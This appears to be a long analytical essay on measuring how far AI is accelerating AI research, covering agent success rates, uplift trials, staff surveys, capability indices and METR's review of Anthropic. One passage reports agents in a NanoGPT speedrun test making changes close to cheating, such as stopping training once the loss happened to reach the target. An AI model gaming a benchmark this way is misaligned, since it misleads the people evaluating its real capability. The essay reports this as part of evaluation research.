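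Those answers are hypothetical, and a team can cope with a lot for three months. Losing colleagues may also hurt less than having everyone work more slowly, because a smaller team spends less time coordinating. Still, 1.4 to 1.7 is far below an elevenfold rise in running time. OpenAI's capability trend also shows nothing close to an elevenfold change. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's somewhat different index.

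Perhaps the most persuasive evidence of agent use in the September report is that researchers asked their colleagues for help less often. Several OpenAI teams hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. An agent may be running only because someone was curious or forgot to stop it, but people stop asking colleagues for help when they no longer need it. The decline shows only that agents are good at troubleshooting.

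### Success rates, and who chooses the tasks

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This rate is more relevant than hours or dollars because it measures whether the work got done.

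The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them and 25% of those to write inference code, which runs finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

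Agents' overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve, because researchers change which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of delegated tasks and inference coding the rest, the overall success rate is 0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% = 30%. If monitoring grows to four tenths, the overall rate rises by more than half, to 0.4 × 79% + 0.6 × 25% = 47%.

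The overall rate can also understate improvement. Suppose agents improve to 90% on monitoring and 40% on inference coding, and researchers trust them enough to go back to delegating nine coding tasks for every monitoring task. The overall rate is then 45%, slightly lower than before, although the agents are better at both.

OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the increase. Its September report shows that between January and August, agent use grew notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest published success rates. The changing mix of work has therefore probably inflated the increase. It is impossible to tell by how much, because the September data count tokens (the units of text a model processes), not tasks, and the mix among two-to-four-hour tasks may have changed differently. The changing mix seems unlikely to explain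 the whole doubling, given how much better models became on fixed tests over the same period.

Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they measure inflation, and they solve it by pricing a fixed basket of goods. Similarly, OpenAI could publish success rates for each kind of task in both March and October, so that anyone could compare the two months with the mix of tasks held constant. Better still, the company could keep a set of real tasks from March and give them to every new model.

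What "success" means also depends on how outcomes are judged and whether human help is allowed. In the September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed a lot of exploratory research. Some published success rates also include tasks where a person stepped in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that analysis. Anthropic uses a stricter standard and counts a Claude Code session as successful only if it needed no corrections. It reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a Claude model judges the sessions, and changes in workload affect this rate too.

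Outside tests suggest a lower standard of work than these rates imply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page summarises a November 2026 test of six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks differed from those behind the rates, and an agent can finish an assignment without doing it as well as a good employee would. OpenAI's researchers also say that apparently finished work often contains mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

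### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named, though models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models, as Infobae reports.

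This evidence is thin because it rests on a few people's memories, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a conversation. People may also be slow to credit a machine for their best work. But the evidence concerns a part of research where AI had contributed little, and the answers changed between two models released about two months apart. One researcher said that people still judge ideas better, but had no confidence that this would last. If later reports named ideas that Codex had proposed unprompted and that were used in a released model, that would be more important than another doubling in spending.

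### Counting the whole job

Code, monitoring and ideas are only part of a researcher's work. To cover all of it, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a task list modelled on O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O*NET's own entries are too vague for this. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

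Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large pieces of the task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

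Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index on this scale. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. The index is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two cover how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute.

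An index like this is much harder to misread than a share of code, because tasks that AI cannot do still count in the total, but it has other weaknesses. A scale with steps can make a small change look large. If AI improves slightly on many tasks, moving them from just below level 4 to just above it, the share it leads will jump. The share can also rise without Claude taking over anything that people used to do, if Claude takes on thousands of small repairs that nobody would otherwise have made. Another weakness is that Anthropic derives the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's own concerns about the lack of a standard method and about using AI to evaluate AI's work.

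A deeper problem, Epoch AI points out, is that any such list describes how people do research today, and AI may not need all the same steps. For example, agents that can share information directly might never need to write a memo summarising their findings. Progress could then speed up even though some steps on the list had not been automated.

### What would be hard to inflate

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, several of which draw on accounts and permissions instead of output. One is the capital share of AI R&D spending, meaning the percentage that goes to compute. The idea is that a company that replaces researchers with AI will spend relatively more on compute and less on salaries.

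Auditors could check this number, and raising it costs money. But it can rise without agents replacing any staff. A company that spends $3 billion a year on research staff and $7 billion on compute has a capital share of 70%. If it cuts staff spending to $2 billion and spends the other billion on agents, the share rises to 80%. If it keeps all its staff and buys another $5 billion of compute for bigger training runs, the share is $12 billion out of $15 billion, which is also 80%.

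The way a company divides its compute among research activities, another of the 14 measures, can separate these cases. The share going to its own agents rises in the first case and falls in the second. This figure is probably the hardest to inflate while compute is scarce, because a chip running an agent cannot run an experiment at the same time. A company would have to slow its own research to create a false impression. The figure should also be practical to publish, since Anthropic already sorts some of its compute by purpose and reported that safety work received about 6% of its AI R&D compute during one week in July.

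Chan and colleagues also suggest lists of what AI systems may do without a person's approval, and software that tracks how researchers spend their time. A permission list is easy to verify and covers human checking, which limits how fast research can go. However, a careless company could grant permissions that its agents' reliability did not justify. Time records would show whether researchers had stopped doing a task, but people object to having their employer log their day.

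Companies are least willing to publish the most useful data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that it could help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report commercially sensitive measures to governments in confidence, with perhaps only industry-wide totals published.

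### A ranking

From most to least informative about how far AI has really taken over AI R&D:

1. **Unaided success on each kind of task, with the mix held constant.** It would reveal both what AI can do alone and which work still holds researchers back. A rise from 25% to 70% on inference code would mean much more than a rise from 79% to 95% on monitoring.
2. **The share of all research work that AI leads.** Only this figure covers the whole job. It ranks lower because it depends on ratings by the company's own AI, and it would move to the top if outsiders did the rating.
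3. **The share of research compute that goes to agents.** A company has to give something up to raise it. But it measures how much the company is betting on its agents, and the bet could be a bad one.
4. **The source of the main ideas.** A few interviews cannot establish a trend, though they cover work that the other figures mostly miss.
5. **Merged code per engineer.** It measures actual output, but only of one activity, and it rises with every line that was not worth writing.
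6. **Agent-workdays and spending at list prices.** These confirm that researchers find agents useful enough to keep starting them. Beyond that, waste and progress look the same.
7. **The share of code that AI writes.** It cannot exceed 100%, and at Anthropic it is most of the way there. Whatever happens to the pace of research from now on, this number will hardly move.

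## How to measure how much AI speeds up researchers

Figures on code and agents describe what researchers do with AI. Uplift also depends on how much the same people would have done without it, and nobody can observe both for the same piece of work. Randomised trials come closest because some of the work is done without AI. Work records cover only what people did with AI, so someone has to estimate what they would have done without it. Survey respondents estimate the whole effect from memory. Another method compares what people and AI agents achieve for the same money, rather than measuring researchers' uplift.

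### Randomised trials

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on large projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, and then compared how long the two groups of tasks took. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, which would have biased the comparison.

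There were 246 tasks, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's website. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts expected 38–39%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), an uplift of 1 / 1.19 = 0.84. Afterwards the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*.

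The slowdown result is now out of date, since it applied to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their code so well that they had little to learn from AI. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is more lasting evidence. They overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.4 if "20% faster" means 20% more work per hour, or about 1.5 if it means 20% less time per task.

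In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, an uplift of 1.22 (the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more). They took 4% less time for the 47 new recruits, an uplift of 1.04 (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some people declined to join. Developers who did join had to submit each task before learning whether they could use AI on it, so they risked having to do it without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held some tasks back for this reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without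 AI.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds from the trial three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining seven is 14%. If the developer withholds all five, the measured saving is zero.

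METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, though only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. Some developers refused because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, rather than because they wanted to use AI. Task times were also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

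Trials like this get harder to run as AI gets more useful. At an uplift of 1.2, a task that takes five hours with AI takes six without it, which is a minor inconvenience. At an uplift of 4, the same task takes 20 hours without AI, and few people will agree to that for half of their work. The people AI helps most drop out first, so the measured uplift could stay modest even as the true uplift became very large.

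METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting small effects.

A better option for AI companies is the staggered release that Cotra suggests, where some teams get a new model before others. Nobody has to give up a tool they already use, so there is much less reason to refuse. But this method measures only the gain over the previous model.

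### Work records

Coding agents keep a transcript of everything they do, so researchers can study time savings with less effort than other methods require. Amy Deng, in an analysis for METR (2026), collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Deng measured the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time by the time spent gave time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold for the seven people.

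The person with the largest time saving usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents. METR's trials had developers complete tasks one at a time, so their results may not reflect this way of working.

Deng calls the results a soft upper bound on uplift because people give AI low-value tasks that they would never have done by hand. In a check of eight pieces of one staff member's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. People also spend part of the day working without a coding agent.

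These two corrections can greatly reduce a large estimate. Suppose someone spends four hours of an eight-hour day in meetings and the other four using Claude Code, which makes coding four times as fast. The coding would have taken 16 hours by hand. If 47% of it wasn't needed, 8.5 hours' worth remains. Adding the meetings gives 12.5 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, an uplift of 1.56. That is probably a little too low, because the extra work is usually worth something.

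The estimates of how long the work would take without AI are also shaky. Deng could check them against only 34 estimates by people. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of these and were usually longer, which raises the estimated speedup. Counting only windows with a typed message also raises it, because this leaves out the time a person may spend reading an agent's work without typing.

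When Deng asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made them, all of their answers were below the figure from their transcripts. So people's own estimates are not always higher than those from transcripts. But the transcript figure could be too high, so this does not prove the staff right.

Epoch AI used a similar method on the engineers who build OpenAI's Codex. It also describes its result as an upper bound, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. An upper bound can still rule out higher estimates. If a company's staff report a tenfold uplift but their transcripts show a threefold saving, the staff's estimate is almost certainly too high.

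### Surveys

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May 2026. It asked separately about speed and value, because AI may speed people up most on tasks that matter little. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

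Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. They gave the 2025 figure from memory, and METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found that AI slowed developers down. The trial involved different people and a different question, but 1.3 may well be too high.

The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. Seven respondents gave a figure of 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

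Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. The first row below comes from an earlier Anthropic survey. The second comes from a system card, a report Anthropic publishes with a new model, as quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. The last two are based on The Indian Express, which reports that the October figure was double the one for Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Who answered | Self-reported uplift |
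|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude models | engineers and researchers | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | fewer than 20 heavy users | median 2, mean over 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | 130 people in a Slack poll | about 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | staff, in informal polls | about 6 |
| Best internal model (October 2026) | staff, in informal polls and interviews | about 12 |

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's response to the fourfold figure, thought it very unlikely that the true uplift was that high. He guessed, with low confidence, that it was 1.55. Anthropic had published almost nothing about the poll, and had not said exactly what it asked or how long people spent answering. Staff may have been estimating how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which is different from the uplift and usually larger. Greenblatt also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees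 privately put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Anthropic's own reasoning gave another reason to doubt the uplift of about 4 that it was observing. The company estimated that AI would double its overall progress only at an uplift of roughly 40, whereas Greenblatt thinks about 5 would be enough. If Anthropic really needs 40 on its scale, then a 4 on that scale cannot be a true fourfold uplift. Greenblatt said that believing the figure of 4 would cut the expected wait for fully automated coding from four years to about 1.3.

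Surveys can also understate AI's abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It used the answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI R&D. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises almost every part of the survey's design. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic also told respondents that the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

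Five of the 16 at first gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR counted this as a significant error in the original report. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate R&D, but based its conclusion on other evidence. When Anthropic asked a similar question about Mythos Preview, four of 18 people said it could replace an entry-level researcher.

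The self-reports still deserve some weight, because the errors measured in other studies seem too small to explain away the estimate of 12. People overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.45 in METR's first trial, and respondents to its survey reported speed gains 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as their gains in value. If Anthropic's staff made both mistakes to the same degree, their estimate of 4 would fall to about 1.3 to 1.8, which fits Greenblatt's guess. Their estimate of 12 would fall to about 4 to 5.5, near the bottom of the range that Cotra thinks is needed to double the pace of AI progress. These corrections are crude, and nobody knows whether the same errors apply to different people using far better models.

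Other evidence supports a middle position. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the spring of 2026 starts from merged code, so it does not depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's November assessment, which found the interviews and polls at Anthropic consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though "challenging to interpret". According to the same post, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was probably too low, although he was probably right about the poll.

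### The price of a 1% improvement

Trials, records and surveys all concern people who use AI. METR (2026) proposed a measure of what AI agents can do by themselves, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the person on a larger one.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Over 82 successive records, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. The problem is far smaller than a real training run, but at least one method invented for it, an optimiser called Muon, is now widely used. In an earlier note, METR (2026) pointed out that a contest with such a long history also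 gives a rough idea of what human progress costs.

1. **Price the human work.** Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours and saved 9.8% of the training time, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model estimated the effort behind all the recent records, and METR scaled its answers up because they were lower than the contributors' own. That gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounded the price to $2,500.
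2. **Give agents a budget.** Six models each started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. That had to cover both the model's own running costs and the chips for its experiments.
3. **Check the gains.** Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster by luck. METR ran the promising ones again, at least 40 times each. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 had gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.
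4. **Find where the curves cross.** For $3,300, a person should gain 3,300 / 2,500 = 1.3%, and Opus 4.8 had gained about as much for the same money. Its expenditure horizon is therefore $3,300. GPT-5.5's is $2,300, and the two models that made no progress have horizons of $0.

After the crossing, the agents' progress levels off. A person with $10,000 should gain about 4%, well over twice what the best agent achieved. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and find little left on a second try. The runs were wasteful, with experiments accounting for 70–90% of the cost of most of them, but cheaper runs would not have enabled the agents to find more improvements.

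The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes were close to cheating, such as stopping training as soon as the loss happened to reach the target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work.

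| Cost of a 1% gain by people | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 estimate for a 1% gain is probably too low, because METR did not count the roughly 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That comes to 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours of direct work that the two contributors averaged. If that is typical, a 1% gain costs nearly $5,000, and the true horizons lie between the last two rows. The size of the agents' gains would not change, and even 1.5% is very little in a contest where people have already made training many times faster.

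A bigger limitation of METR's test is that people and agents never worked together. One contributor said that the bottleneck in the contest was ideas, not compute, so an agent that can't find good ideas could do badly by itself and still save a researcher hours on the rest of the work.

The results are also old for this field. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. It suggests that Opus 5 might do better, partly because it needs 26% fewer steps. METR's curves give little reason to expect a large gain from that alone, since the earlier models ran out of ideas before they ran out of money. A model that found better ideas would shift the horizon a lot. METR's *Notes* listed research updates up to 16 November 2026 but no newer results, so the published horizons do not establish what the best current models can do.

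Repeating the test on NanoGPT will not be straightforward. In trial runs from a much older record, Opus 4.7 applied tricks from later records that were in its training data, which made it look more inventive than it was. Newer models' training data will cover more of the contest's history, and their developers may have trained them on the contest itself. At some point, an agent's returns may also no longer diminish faster than a person's. The agent would then be better value at any budget, so the two curves would never cross and there would be no horizon to report.

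### If only one method is affordable

An evaluator with access to an AI company and money for only one method should usually ask for a survey, repeated whenever staff start using a new model. A survey gives weak evidence of how large the uplift is, but it takes only a few hours of people's time, covers every kind of work and includes models nobody outside the company has seen. Most of the faults in existing surveys would take almost no effort to fix.

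- **Ask about value.** A good question is how many months a team would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. OpenAI's question about how much of their team people would give up to keep their agents is another good one, because it resembles a choice that managers really make.
- **Ask managers.** METR recommends surveying them, or staff who study productivity, because they are closer to deciding whether AI tools are worth the money.
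- **Let people give any number.** The survey should have a neutral title, and if the company questions anyone about their answer, it should question everyone.
- **Go back to the same people.** If they overestimate by a similar factor each time, the change between two rounds will be more accurate than either answer. Their forecasts can also be checked against what they report later.
- **Publish the details.** Readers need the exact wording, the number of people asked, the number who answered, the spread of answers and roughly how long people took.

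A different measurement would be more worthwhile in two cases. If the company is about to give its staff a new model, the evaluator should ask it to choose at random which teams get it first. Making half of the teams wait a few weeks would allow a real comparison between teams with and without the model. If the worry is that AI will soon do research with nobody directing it, the evaluator should ask for an expenditure horizon on one of the company's own optimisation problems. The company already knows what it paid people to make progress on that problem, and it can check that the solutions were not in the model's training data.

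## How to check whether AI capabilities are improving faster

Researchers can work much faster without producing better models any sooner, so the direct check is to measure whether models now improve more in a year than they used to. No single test can track this for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%.

### One scale for many tests

A capabilities index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's version for mathematics questions, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

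P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A computer looks for the values of all three that best reproduce the scores models really got.

Suppose a is 1 throughout, and an old benchmark has difficulty 0. Model A scores 88% on it, which puts the model's ability at 2. Model A scores 12% on a newer benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 4. Model B takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 5, which is 3 units above model A's. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires scores on at least four of them for each model.

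The units of these indices are arbitrary. Epoch AI put its mathematics index on a scale comparable with the ECI by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had picked 30 and 70, the scores would have changed and every slope would have doubled, but the ratio between two slopes would have stayed the same. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore a change of slope, not a high score. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits a two-piece line to its models' scores over time and compares the later slope with the earlier one.

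Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, started as a copy of Epoch AI's. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI*.

Even a ratio of slopes assumes that a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The size of each step comes from the statistical model, so if the formula stretches the top of the scale, steady progress will look like an acceleration. I think the index still has some use, since a unit of ability corresponds to a fixed change in the odds of answering a given question correctly. But I would want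 evidence from outside the index before believing that the rate of progress has doubled.

### How long a faster pace takes to show

A single model scoring above the trend is weak evidence that AI capabilities are improving faster, because scores scatter around any trend. Companies release models of different sizes, and the scores themselves are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score of OpenAI's o1-mini runs from about 133 to 138.

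Suppose the baseline is known to be 15 points a year, models typically score about 3 points above or below their trend, a new frontier model arrives every two months, and the pace then changes. The standard error of the new slope (its typical error from scatter alone) is 3/√S, where S is the sum of the squared differences, in years, between each release date and the average release date.

Five models released two months apart have release dates 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 months from the average. In years, the squares of these distances add up to 0.278, so the standard error is 3 / √0.278 = 5.7 points a year. A doubling adds 15 points a year, or 2.6 standard errors, which is above the usual rule-of-thumb threshold of two for an effect to stand out.

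| Months since the first faster model | Models | Standard error (points a year) | Doubling, in standard errors | 1.3-fold rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 7 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 9 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 18 | 10 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 2.3 |

A doubling stands out after about 8 months and a 1.3-fold rise after about 18. An unlucky run of models would delay either.

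In this calculation, the new line can start at any height, so a one-off jump cannot be mistaken for a steeper slope. An analyst who was sure there had been no jump could detect the doubling after 6 months and the smaller rise after 12.

In practice the baseline is uncertain too. If it is estimated from ten earlier models with the same scatter, a doubling of the pace is still detectable after 8 months, but a 1.3-fold rise now takes about two and a half years to detect, and the pace may well have changed again by then. Outsiders must also wait for the company to release its models. An index can therefore detect a large acceleration within a year, but it is a poor way to detect a moderate one.

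### The acceleration of 2024

Progress already sped up once, before AI did much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes at a given success rate, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Since the first reasoning models came out, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among models without reasoning.

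In April 2026 Epoch AI tested this more carefully on four measures. For each measure it compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This penalises curves that fit past data well only because they are flexible. Epoch AI also ran versions that filled in the days between releases, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

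On three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index), one line for reasoning models and another for the rest fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper fit about as well, so it is unclear from the data whether the pace had settled at a new rate or was still rising.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. A change would also be hard to detect because the data covered only about a year before reasoning models. Still, the result is a warning that progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task that companies were training for.

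People developed reasoning training, and it roughly doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improved. So a second doubling would not by itself be evidence that AI had started to speed up AI research.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a second doubling comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, conducted from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

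METR received most of the data it asked for, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This included:

- benchmark results for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents had spent on them;
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- training compute, broken down by area;
- headcounts, and records of which staff had contributed which advances;
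- surveys of uplift by team, counts of merged code, and spending on agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which did not cover particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met with the team often. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

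AECI scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is about as wide as expected. In the worked example, the interval for a doubling would be about 1.55 to 2.45 after a year, and wider if the baseline were uncertain.

METR's overall judgement, a doubling with a range of 1.3 to 3, is separate from this calculation. It draws on everything the team saw and applies to well-specified tasks. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary, reports that most of the project's staff hold this view, though they still disagree among themselves. Beforehand, they thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because it would probably require remarkably fast growth in inputs other than compute.

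Nobody outside Anthropic could use three of the models behind the result. The Indian Express reports that these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

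It is right to add internal models to a trend, but inconsistent dates can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose models improve by 15 points a year and are released three months after they finish training. The first and last models in the trend finish training a year apart, so their scores differ by 15 points. If an analyst dates the first by its release and the last by the end of its training, those 15 points appear to have taken nine months. The apparent rate is then 20 points a year, 1.33 times the true rate.

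**Compute.** METR is confident that training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but the baseline already included steady growth. Only faster growth could have made the line steeper, and METR had the figures to check for that.

**Redactions.** METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and the findings did depend on it. The redacted report kept METR's conclusions and a table showing which evidence METR could and could not discuss. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended the redactions partly on safety grounds, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

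That is a reasonable worry, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, as METR admits. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. There is some evidence that METR did not simply defer to its host. KSL reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

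### A steeper line, or a step?

Luisa Rodriguez, who discussed the report on the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the philosopher Toby Ord has made the strongest criticism of the 1.9 figure. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Ord estimates an acceleration of only about 1.4 times after allowing for this jump.

Anthropic's published scores make that number plausible. Its earlier models improved by about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above their trend. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year's progress would be 25.8 points. Treating all 5.8 points as a one-off gain and subtracting them leaves 20, or about 1.5 times the old rate. Subtracting all of them favors Ord's view, because if the pace had already picked up in October 2025, part of the 5.8 points came from the acceleration.

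METR's confidence about compute doesn't fully answer this. A company's training compute can grow at a steady average rate but arrive in lumps, and a lump early in a short period makes the trend fitted to that period differ from the underlying one. The clearest test is whether the models after Mythos Preview kept improving at the faster rate. They had only about six months before METR finished, which is slightly too short for a doubling to stand out in the worked example, but a few more models should settle the question.

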